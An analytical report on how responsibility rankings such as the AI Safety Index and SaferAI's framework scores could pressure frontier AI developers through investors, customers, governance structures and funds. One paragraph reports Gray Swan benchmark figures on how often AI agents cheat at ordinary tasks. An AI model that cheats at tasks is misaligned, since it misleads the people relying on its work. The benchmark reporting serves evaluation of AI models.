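# How responsibility rankings act on firms through investors, customers, employees and the press, and which of these routes reach frontier AI developers

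## What a responsibility ranking is and how a grade could cost a company something

A responsibility ranking is a published comparison that grades companies on their social, ethical or safety conduct. The publisher may call it a scorecard, an index or a benchmark, and may give the results as letter grades, percentages or an ordered list. Such rankings exist for drug makers, clothing brands, banks and oil companies. Since 2023 several organisations have also published them for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

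A ranking doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. A company with an F loses funding, customers or staff over the grade only if investors, business customers, employees or job-seekers decide to act on it. Journalists matter mostly because they tell everyone else about the grade.

### Who pays and who reads

Commercial ESG ratings score a company's environmental, social and governance conduct. Firms such as MSCI and Morningstar Sustainalytics sell them, mainly to investors. The ratings therefore have an audience from the start, but they cover what investors want to know. MSCI's ratings, for instance, measure how far environmental and social problems threaten the company's own finances, not how much harm the company does.

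Non-profit benchmarks of large companies are funded differently. For example, governments and foundations pay for the Access to Medicine Index, which compares big drug companies, and anyone can read it for free. No reader has asked for it, so the publisher has to find people who will use it.

Scorecards of AI developers mostly resemble the non-profit benchmarks, though they are newer and cover a dozen companies or fewer. Their intended readers vary. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, offers its scorecards of AI models to businesses that must approve a model before staff use it. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* names families and educators as the intended audience. Other raters, including the publisher of the scorecard used below as the main example, write for policymakers and the general public.

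### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, press reports, benchmark results and a survey emailed to each company. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4) and information sharing (10). The indicators range from whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy to whether it has a credible strategy for controlling AI systems that exceed human abilities.

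Seven outside reviewers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager of Oxford, graded the companies. They were volunteers, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in the domains close to their expertise. They graded against an absolute standard and could weight the indicators within a domain as they chose. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

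| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The institute rounds scores down to a letter grade, so OpenAI's 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B- and only Mistral would have an F. The rounding matters because headlines give the letters without the decimals. eWeek's headline, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, would be false if Anthropic had a B-.

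A more serious weakness in the evidence, which the Future of Life Institute concedes, is that companies choose what to disclose, the institute cannot check their claims, and poor disclosure is hard to tell apart from poor practice. The four companies that did not return the survey rank in the bottom four places, partly because answering it is one of the 37 indicators. xAI had answered before but did not this time, which is at least consistent with xAI expecting a bad grade to do it little harm.

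### Other raters of the same companies

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on their safety frameworks alone. These are the published policies in which a developer explains how it will identify and contain catastrophic risks. Working for SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, they compared each framework with 65 weighted criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Most of the twelve could improve a lot by copying existing provisions, since a company that adopted the best one on every criterion would score 54%.

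The scores measure the wording of a company's policy, not its practice. A company that says it "will" do something scores higher than one that says it "may consider" it, whether or not either does it. On this measure Meta (21%) ranks just above Google DeepMind (20%), while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers put DeepMind well ahead. Both rankings can be right because they measure different things, but a company with two ranks will quote the higher one. The scores also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had assessed.

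Gray Swan, a security company, runs its own safety tests on models as they come out and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which does not grade companies. By early December 2026 it had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. On its test of how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while two of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models, Neon and Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. A purchaser choosing between models can use these figures directly. They help an engineer deciding whether to work for Google DeepMind less, because one of its models cheated more than twice as often as another.

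### What raters expect a grade to do

The Future of Life Institute says that competition may reward companies for putting profit before safety, and that its index is meant to counter this by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". According to a July 2025 TIME article reproduced by Longterm Wiki, both the institute and SaferAI hope regular ratings will give companies an incentive to improve. In a passage from its ratings site, quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, SaferAI says it also aims to make private actors more accountable.

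Stelling and colleagues write more specifically that developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. This claim is useful because it identifies two things a developer needs and could lose, but the support for it is thin. They cite four works: a 1997 study of what makes companies attractive to job-seekers, a business-school article on recruitment, an entry on naming and shaming corporate offenders, and a work on contraceptive use among Nigerian school pupils, which must be a referencing error. The claim may well be true, but it remains a hypothesis for AI developers because none of these works is about them.

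That claim also doesn't match the same paper's intended readers. The paper lists regulators, investors, businesses that deploy AI, and civil society groups, but not job-seekers, the people through whom reputation would affect hiring.

### From a grade to a company's decision

"Reputational pressure" is shorthand for a sequence of events, all of which must happen for a grade to put pressure on a company. An audience sees the grade, trusts it, cares about what it measures, has something the company needs, and acts on the grade. The company then has to connect its loss with the grade.

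Raters are best at getting their grades seen. The Future of Life Institute lists *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters among the outlets that featured the December 2025 edition of its ranking, and its newsletter has more than 70,000 subscribers. It is less clear whether a purchasing officer filling in a supplier form in March remembers a headline from December.

Trust is harder, partly because of money. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, a standard that a group of AI evaluators drew up to secure their independence. He argues that its employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot stop an evaluator from going easy on a company to keep future access to its models. He is writing about organisations that test models, but the same doubts can apply to a ranking.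 Financial ties can be close even when the evaluator discloses them. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees.

The raters have ties to the companies or criteria in their rankings. Gray Swan sells private testing to AI labs. SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, an Emirati company that then came third of twelve in SaferAI's scoring; Stelling and colleagues disclose this. The Future of Life Institute gives credit for endorsing the October 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence. These ties don't make the grades wrong, but they give readers who want to ignore a grade a respectable reason to do so.

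Even an audience that trusts the grade may not care about what went into it. A hospital that wants a chatbot needs to know whether the product will leak patient data. User privacy is only one of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index, and the overall grade combines it with others, such as military contracts and plans for superintelligence. The Cloud Security Alliance and Common Sense Media avoid this problem by each rating for one kind of reader, but they leave out most of what worries the Future of Life Institute.

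People can act on a grade only if they have an alternative. A customer who wants both a leading model and a responsible supplier can choose between Anthropic at C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind at C, since none has an A. The gap between Anthropic and xAI could plausibly lead a customer to move a contract, but the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, about a quarter of a grade point, probably could not.

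Finally, for a ranking to change a company's conduct, someone has to tell the company why it lost the engineer or the sale. An engineer who turns down a job offer tends to give a polite reason or none, and a fund that sells its shares seldom explains why. Managers who think they lost the engineer over salary will raise salaries instead of changing the conduct that earned the poor grade.

### How a group without leverage can borrow it

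The Future of Life Institute supplies nothing that OpenAI or xAI needs, so it cannot go on strike, cancel an order or call in a loan. Jeff Frooman's 1999 article in the *Academy of Management Review* includes groups in this position when it classifies the ways stakeholders (people and groups with an interest in what a firm does) try to influence a firm. *Stakeholder Influence*, a practitioners' guide to the article, explains that firms need resources such as labour, finance and revenue, and that whoever supplies a resource gains some control over the firm.

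A group's choice of strategy then depends on whether the firm needs the group and whether the group needs the firm. If the firm needs the group, the group can act directly. Otherwise, it must work through an ally who supplies a resource the firm needs. Frooman calls it a withholding strategy when a group threatens to cut off the resource, which is credible only if the group can do without the firm. A group that depends on the firm instead keeps supplying the resource and attaches conditions to its use, which Frooman calls a usage strategy.

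| | The group can do without the firm | The group needs the firm |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm needs the group** | Withhold directly | Attach conditions directly |
| **The firm does not need the group** | Persuade an ally to withhold | Persuade an ally to attach conditions |

Frooman's example is tuna. In the 1980s the big canners bought fish from boats whose purse seine nets also killed more than 100,000 dolphins a year. The Earth Island Institute, an environmental group in San Francisco, began its campaign on 11 April 1988, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *United States consumers boycott tuna to protect dolphins, 1988-1990*. The group's own purchases of tuna were unimportant, but it called on consumers to boycott StarKist and got a video of dolphins dying in the nets onto the main television networks. By 1990 about 60% of the public knew of the issue. On 12 April 1990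 StarKist's owner, Heinz, announced that it would sell only dolphin-safe tuna. Danaher and Mark recount that the two other major brands followed within hours. StarKist then applied a usage strategy to its own suppliers by making them give up the nets.

Rankers should be cautious about taking encouragement from the StarKist boycott, because it had advantages that a scorecard of AI developers lacks by default. Shoppers could easily give up StarKist, and viewers of the video didn't have to trust a panel of experts. The campaign made a single demand, and Heinz knew from the boycott exactly why it was losing customers. A ranker can build in some of these advantages, for example by asking for one change at a time.

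Hendry tested Frooman's scheme in 2005 by interviewing 28 people at four environmental groups, including Greenpeace and the Natural Resources Defense Council. The interviews gave some support to all six propositions Hendry drew from the scheme, but it was too simple to describe the strategies and alliances the groups actually used. The table is therefore a decent starting point for deciding whom a ranker should approach, but it doesn't reliably predict how the alliance will go.

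### The leverage condition

Finding an ally with leverage is still not enough if the change costs the company more than the ally can take away. The comparison fits on one line:

**p × s × L > C**

Here p is the chance that the audience sees and trusts the ranking, s is the share of the audience that then acts on it, L is what the company would lose if the whole audience acted, and C is the cost of the change the ranker asks for. A channel, the route from one audience to the company, works only if the left side is larger. The formula was devised for this report and is not an established result, and nobody has measured its terms for an AI developer.

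Suppose a developer earns $200 million a year in profit from business customers, so that L is $200 million. Suppose also that the chance of these customers seeing and trusting a bad grade is 0.3, and that 5% of them would then leave. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.05 × $200 million, or $3 million a year. Publishing a whistleblowing policy might cost $500,000 in lawyers' and managers' time. That is less than the expected loss, so the condition holds, and a company that compares the two amounts will publish. Delaying a new model by three months for further safety tests might cost $300 million in profit, which is a hundred times the expected loss, so the condition fails.

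More publicity would not make the delay worthwhile for the company, because even if every customer saw the grade, believed it and left, the company would lose $200 million, less than the $300 million cost of the delay. When L is smaller than C, the ranker needs to reach a different audience, reach several audiences whose combined effect would cost the company more than C, or make a smaller request.

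Real recommendations span the same range. The Future of Life Institute advises Z.ai to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy, and advises Anthropic to restore its weakened commitments to pause development. Its website lists both among improvements that need "relatively modest effort". That is fair for the whistleblower policy, but a company that pauses while its rivals carry on could lose far more than legal fees.

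The formula overstates a ranking's influence on a company because it counts the whole expected loss, rather than only the part that the change would avert. One change may improve a grade only slightly. If reviewers weighted the four governance indicators equally, which the index does not require, going from nothing to full marks on one of them would add one point to Z.ai's governance score and a sixth of a point to its overall score. The overall score would rise from 0.88 to about 1.05, and the grade from a D- to a D. In the invented example, suppose such a small improvement kept only a tenth of the departing customers. The policy would then save $300,000 and cost $500,000, so even the cheap change would not be worth its cost.

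The company also acts on its own estimates of these terms. A developer that has never heard a customer mention a safety grade will set s to zero, even if its customers privately care about the grade. An audience can correct that estimate by saying in advance what it will do, as the tuna boycotters did. But L depends on how much of the company's revenue, capital or talent the audience supplies, so neither the ranker nor the audience can exaggerate it for long.

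## Finding out whom each AI developer depends on

In the leverage condition, L is what a company would lose if a whole audience acted. A ranker can estimate it by finding out who elects the company's board, who supplies it with new money and who pays for its products. Listed companies publish most of this information. In the United States, a company's annual proxy statement lists its large shareholders and their voting power. Its annual report breaks revenue down by line of business and lists cash, debts and spending commitments. A company that is about to list puts the same information in a prospectus. Private companies publish only what they choose, so a ranker has to piece the rest together from press reports and investors' announcements.

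The table shows the position in December 2026 of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades, and of Microsoft and Amazon, which own stakes in developers and sell those developers' models to businesses. The column on outside money is a judgement about the next year or so.

| Company | Where its shares trade | Who controls the votes | Need for outside money | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
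| Anthropic | Nasdaq, since November 2026 | Founders hold 50.1% of the general vote; a trust elects 4 of 7 directors | Low for now | Mostly businesses |
| OpenAI | Private, preparing to list | A non-profit foundation appoints the board | High | ChatGPT subscribers, businesses, some advertisers |
| Google DeepMind | Through Alphabet, Nasdaq | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Low | Advertisers, cloud customers |
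| Meta | Nasdaq | Mark Zuckerberg | Low | Almost entirely advertisers |
| Z.ai | Hong Kong, since January 2026 | No majority holder | High | Chinese businesses and public bodies |
| Alibaba Cloud | Through Alibaba, New York and Hong Kong | A partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | Low | Online merchants, cloud customers |
| xAI | Through SpaceX, since June 2026 | Elon Musk | Moderate | Satellite internet users, governments, Anthropic, advertisers on X |
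| DeepSeek | Private | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Unclear | Developers who pay by use |
| Mistral | Private | Founders and private investors | High | European businesses and governments |
| Microsoft | Nasdaq | No controlling holder | Low | Mostly businesses |
| Amazon | Nasdaq | No controlling holder | Low | Shoppers, sellers, cloud customers, advertisers |

### Which developers are still private

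Six of the nine graded companies now have shares that anyone can buy, either directly or through a parent, though discussions of AI developers often assume that they are private and are offered more money than they can use. Only OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral remain private.

Anthropic is the most recent developer to list. It priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The banks running the sale used their full option to buy another 147 million shares. On 20 November the company reported share sales totalling $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought a further $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price.

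Press reports valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, based on about 18.1 billion shares, including options and stock promised to staff. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* uses the final prospectus to calculate a value of $1.10 trillion, based on the 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the sale. The smaller count is the right one for working out how much of the company a fund owns, and by that count buyers in the public offering hold only about 8% of Anthropic. Small investors received less than a fifth of the offering, so most of it went to funds and other institutions.

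xAI reached the stock market inside another company. Musk's rocket and satellite business, SpaceX, took over xAI in February 2026 and listed in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, raising $75 billion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. An investor who objects to xAI's F can therefore sell only by giving up the rockets and satellites as well. Shareholders of Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba face the same difficulty, since AI models are one activity among many at each.

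Oreskovic calls Anthropic the first listed company whose whole business is frontier models. Z.ai, which also does little besides build models, had listed in Hong Kong ten months earlier, but its models trail the leading American ones. OpenAI had not listed when Anthropic did, though it was already preparing to in June. Fortune (2026) reported that month that OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic were all pressing ahead with plans to reach a wider range of investors.

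### Who votes at Anthropic

Buying Anthropic's shares gives an outsider very little control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Held by | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
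| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the final prospectus keeps this arrangement. The article credits a bot as co-author, but its account of the votes matches Anthropic's filing. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the founders' single share is enough to decide all three. The Trust elects the other four, though one of those seats needs an additional approval. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock but have no general vote.

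Anthropic warned investors in its October filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Lichtenberg describes two exceptions. If most of the founders cannot agree how to use their share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders, who then decide the result. The founders' share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Neither is likely soon, but if the founders disagreed over safety, a ranking might affect the outcome.

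The Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, is a more promising audience for a ranker because its members have no money at stake. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five financially disinterested people whose purpose is to keep the company to its mission. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, one place was vacant and the four trustees were Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees choose their own successors, so shareholders cannot vote them out at an annual meeting.

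The Trust's independence has limits, however. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the October filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees are a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. If that is right, they may respond better to a finding about whistleblowing policy than to one about controlling superhuman systems.

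Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects alongside shareholders' financial interests. Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million can sue directors who fail to do this. A 2% stake in Anthropic would cost about $22 billion, so listing made it possible for quite small funds to sue. The law gives informed and disinterested directors strong protection, and a poor grade alone would be weak evidence against them.

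### Who votes at the others

Founders also control SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta. Lichtenberg traces Anthropic's arrangement partly to Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies also sell shares to the public while the founder keeps most of the votes. At Alphabet, Page and Brin own most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and give the pair slightly more than half the total. The outside shareholders of Meta or Alphabet therefore can't outvote the founders, even if they all vote the same way.

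Investors have not penalized founders much for this arrangement. The finance professor Jay Ritter, whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This record gives a fund manager little financial reason to insist on equal votes, though it doesn't show that founder control raises returns, since the most sought-after companies can most easily impose it.

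At Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, each share has one vote and no one holds a majority, so a large enough group of funds could in principle replace the board. Of the companies in the first table, these two are the most open to pressure through shareholder votes, but neither has a grade in the AI Safety Index.

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. The business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. At that point the Foundation owned about 26% of it and Microsoft about 27%, but the Foundation's control comes from its right to appoint directors, not from its stake. The Foundation is a weaker check than these powers suggest because its board and the company's share most of their members.

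The two attorneys general are a less obvious audience. They own no part of OpenAI, but the company needed their consent to restructure. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) in June expects OpenAI to ask them to change the October 2025 agreement if its structure hinders a listing at a good price. OpenAI would then need their consent again, so a ranker with evidence about the company's conduct should have it ready for them.

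### Which companies have to go back to investors

A company's need for investors depends on its spending plans as well as its wealth. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Bercea, and Zinner reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion from the November sales after costs. Those sums total almost $249 billion, more than three times the $70.7 billion in commitments, mostly for computing capacity, that fall due in the twelve months after 30 September. Anthropic could therefore meet those commitments without selling more shares.

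Anthropic's current operations aren't using up much of the money either. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total by October and still had $131 billion of it.

The longer-term commitments are much harder to cover. Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion in total. Roughly $830 billion of that falls after the first year, which is more than three times its cash. Customers will have to supply most of the money, and lenders and shareholders the rest if revenue grows too slowly. A threat to withhold capital from Anthropic is therefore weak in 2027 but could be strong a few years later. A ranker would do better to build relations with investors now than to expect quick results.

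Anthropic's suppliers have a more immediate hold on it. According to Bercea's summary of the final prospectus, Anthropic has committed to buy computing capacity worth at least $121.3 billion from Google, at least $110 billion from Amazon and at least $47.2 billion from Microsoft, plus up to $120.5 billion from a SpaceX subsidiary. Some suppliers also finance Anthropic. Google has made another $10 billion available, subject to conditions, and AMD will buy up to $2.5 billion more stock as Anthropic deploys AMD's chips. Zinner points out that the supply contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but finds no sign that any supplier has used these rights to put pressure on the company. A ranker who wanted suppliers to press Anthropic, which has a C+, would be asking this of companies with lower grades, since Google has a C and SpaceX's AI arm has an F.

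OpenAI has more reason to care what investors think in the coming year. It raised $122 billion in a round that closed in March 2026, after telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Its preparations to go public suggest that private money will not be enough. In the months before it sells shares, OpenAI will have to answer questions from fund managers who can decline to buy, and some of those questions could be about a ranker's findings.

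Alphabet, Amazon and Meta also spend enormous sums, but they have other businesses to pay for them. Early in 2026 Amazon planned capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. These plans roughly matched or exceeded the cash each company's operations produced in 2025, and all three have borrowed to help pay for them. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and Alphabet and Amazon also sold large amounts the following month. Even so, they depend less on lenders than OpenAI does on investors. If bond buyers lost interest, Meta, for example, could build fewer data centres and remain very profitable.

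SpaceX is somewhere between these companies and OpenAI. It has $75 billion from its listing and a satellite business that earns money, but it is paying for xAI's data centres. Alibaba is closer to Meta because its online shopping business supports its cloud and AI spending.

The smaller developers vary more. Z.ai raised about HK$4.3 billion in its listing, enough for about a year of losses at its early 2025 rate, so it will need investors again soon. Mistral has little profit to spend and raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 in a round led by ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang co-founded, funded DeepSeek's early growth, so outside investors had no funding to withhold while DeepSeek was building the models that made it well known.

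### What private investors can ask for

An investor in a private company can negotiate for a board seat, contract terms or a veto over certain decisions. Anthropic gave its investors some of each until its listing. According to the company's charter, holders of its voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). If that director did not approve certain new issues of stock, such as a new employee option plan, investors received protection against dilution. A separate investors' rights agreement probably gave the director further powers, but Anthropic has not published it. Fortune reports that a supermajority of investors could also end the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Investors could have used that power to remove a safeguard, so a ranker should not assume that more investor influence means more safety.

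Investors can also withhold money until a company changes. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI, but could reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October. The attorneys general and OpenAI's own plans also influenced the restructuring, but the $20 billion at stake easily met the leverage condition.

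An investor could write a safety requirement into a contract in the same way. It might, for example, release half its money only after outside testers had examined the next model. No such condition is publicly known, but one could exist because many of these contracts are secret. The closest public example is praise from an investor. When ICONIQ led Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, its partner Divesh Makan said the investment reflected belief in the team's values and its ability to shape responsible AI, according to Anthropic (2025). Makan gave this as a reason for investing and did not say that the money would stop if Anthropic's conduct got worse.

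The best-known use of investor pressure on an AI developer worked against the people trying to hold its chief executive to account. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned within days, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The investors used their leverage to protect the value of their holdings.

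An investor who refuses to join a funding round hurts the company only if nobody else takes the investor's place. Anthropic sold 980 million shares, more than the 825 million it first planned, at a price above its original range, so one absent fund would have made no difference. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might value the stock lower because a public benefit corporation does not put shareholders first, which is something a ranker wants to reward.

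Anthropic's existing shareholders have also accepted temporary limits on selling their shares. The limits last up to 180 days, or up to a year for many of the larger shareholders, and are lifted in stages.

### Who pays for the product

Anthropic depends mainly on business customers. According to its offering website, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. An Emarketer analyst quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* called the company solid with enterprises but uncompetitive as a consumer platform. Anthropic is not building an advertising network.

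That makes business customers the obvious audience, but small ones matter only in large numbers. In October, Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year. A customer worth $100,000 is about one part in 800,000 of those sales, and less than a millionth of the company's lifetime commitments. Losing a thousand such customers at once would reduce sales by $100 million, or about 0.12%. A ranker should therefore look for the few very large buyers, or for a rule that many buyers adopt at once.

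OpenAI's income comes from a wider mix of sources. ChatGPT subscriptions brought in most of its revenue in its early years, sales to businesses have grown quickly, and it began showing advertisements in 2026. Consumers could leave more easily than companies that have built OpenAI's models into their software, but a ranker has to reach millions of them.

Nearly all of Meta's revenue and about three quarters of Alphabet's comes from advertising. In July 2020, more than 1,000 advertisers stopped buying space on Facebook to protest against hate speech on the site, yet the company's revenue for that quarter was 22% higher than a year before. Most of Facebook's millions of small advertisers kept buying. A boycott over AI safety would probably have less effect, because a missing safety framework, unlike hate speech, cannot appear next to a brand's advertisement.

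Governments buy relatively little from the American developers but have other powers over them. In July 2025 the US defence department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, about 1% of what Anthropic now earns in a quarter. Early in 2026, according to Bercea's account of the filing, the department suggested that it could use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A government customer can therefore weaken a developer's safety policy as well as strengthen it. Mistral and Z.ai sell much more to public bodies relative to their size, so officials in Europe and China matter more to them.

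xAI has an unusual customer in Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a reported contract under which Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, or $15 billion a year. A customer of that size could ask xAI for better safety practices as a condition of further orders. In Frooman's terms this would be a usage strategy, because Anthropic needs the capacity too badly to threaten to leave.

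Distributors are the last group to check. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and Microsoft also sells OpenAI's. Any of them could demand better safety evidence before offering a model, and one such demand would have more influence than thousands of individual purchasers. But because they own shares in the developers, they are less likely to drop a model over a poor grade. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $160 billion at the offering price, so dropping Claude would damage one of Amazon's largest investments.

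## Getting funds to buy or sell on a ranking

A fund manager who dislikes a company's rating can sell its shares the same day. Some funds also promise clients that they will favour responsible companies. The fund's mandate, which puts this promise in writing, may bar companies below a certain ESG rating or require the fund's average rating to stay above a minimum. A downgrade may then force the manager to sell, even if the manager's own opinion of the company hasn't changed.

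The fund gets its cash from whoever buys the shares, so the sale takes no money from the company. It can harm the company only by lowering the share price. To attract buyers, the fund must accept a slightly lower price, which raises the company's cost of capital, the return investors require before they will fund it. Suppose investors expect a share to pay $5 a year indefinitely. At $100, a buyer earns 5% a year. If the price falls by 2.37%, to $97.63, a buyer earns 5.12%. The company must now offer 5.12% on any new shares it sells, so a project that would return 5.05% is no longer worth funding. Its managers can cut investment, or fix whatever caused the downgrade and hope the price recovers.

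### Whether funds sell

Berg, Heeb and Kölbel (2023), in *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings*, tested this whole sequence on 3,665 listed US companies. MSCI changed its ESG ratings of these companies 4,679 times between February 2013 and September 2020. The researchers compared companies whose rating had just changed with those whose rating had not. They identified ESG funds by searching fund names and strategy descriptions for words such as "sustain" and "responsible".

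Two years after a downgrade, these funds held 13.1% less of the company than in the month before it, and two years after an upgrade they held 17.1% more. The ratings probably caused these changes, because the same analysis on random dates showed no effect, and allowing for media scandals that might have prompted both the downgrade and the sales barely altered the results.

However, the fall in the funds' holdings after a downgrade took seven months to become statistically detectable. The funds also sold no more after a big drop in MSCI's underlying score than after a small one that crossed the boundary between two letter grades. Berg and colleagues conclude that managers were mainly complying with their mandates and did not treat the downgrade as news about the business. A publisher of letter grades should therefore choose the boundaries carefully. OpenAI narrowly missed a C+ in the AI Safety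 Index, which would matter a great deal to a fund whose mandate required that grade.

The funds followed only MSCI's rating. Once the researchers accounted for it, the scores from Moody's, Sustainalytics, ISS and S&P Global explained none of the remaining differences in holdings. If four established commercial raters did not influence these funds, a free scorecard of AI developers is unlikely to do so by itself. Its publisher would probably achieve more by getting its findings into MSCI's rating.

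Fund managers have a commercial reason to care about ratings, because savers choose funds partly by their labels. In 2016 the research firm Morningstar began awarding funds between one and five globes for sustainability. Hartzmark and Sussman found in a 2019 study that funds in the top category gained more than $24 billion from investors as a result, and those in the bottom category lost more than $12 billion. Since a fund's globes depended on the companies it owned, a manager who held badly rated companies could lose customers.

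That effect may have worn off. Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon (2022), in *Investor Reliance on ESG Ratings and Stock Price Performance*, looked at US share funds whose globes changed in late 2019 and found no effect on money coming in or out. Savers may have noticed the globes when they were new and then gone back to choosing funds by performance.

### Whether the price falls

Berg and colleagues found that in the year after an MSCI downgrade, a company's shares returned 2.37 percentage points less than the market and other known factors would predict. The shortfall grew to 3.78 points after 19 months, and the one-year effect was significantly larger from 2017 onwards than before. Upgrades had no clear effect after a year, though shares had outperformed by 2.62 points after 22 months.

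Sales by ESG funds look much too small to explain these falls. The funds owned about 0.03% of a typical company, and $71 billion out of $36 trillion across the whole sample. Among companies about to be downgraded, they owned 0.059% on average. In a company worth $10 billion, that is $5.9 million of shares, so a 13.1% cut means selling about $770,000 of shares over two years. A 2.37% fall in price removes $237 million from the company's market value, about 300 times as much. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the funds' sales caused the fall. Other investors may also have been watching MSCI's ratings, or some downgrades may have coincided with bad news that the checks missed.

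A change in Sustainalytics' scoring allowed a cleaner test, because it altered companies' scores without any change in their conduct. In October 2019 the financial websites Morningstar and Yahoo! Finance replaced Sustainalytics' old scores with its new ones. Both versions ran from 0 to 100, but high scores were good in the old version and bad in the new one. Microsoft's score went from 75 to 13.8, which meant low risk under the new system but would have looked like a sharp decline to anyone who missed the reversal.

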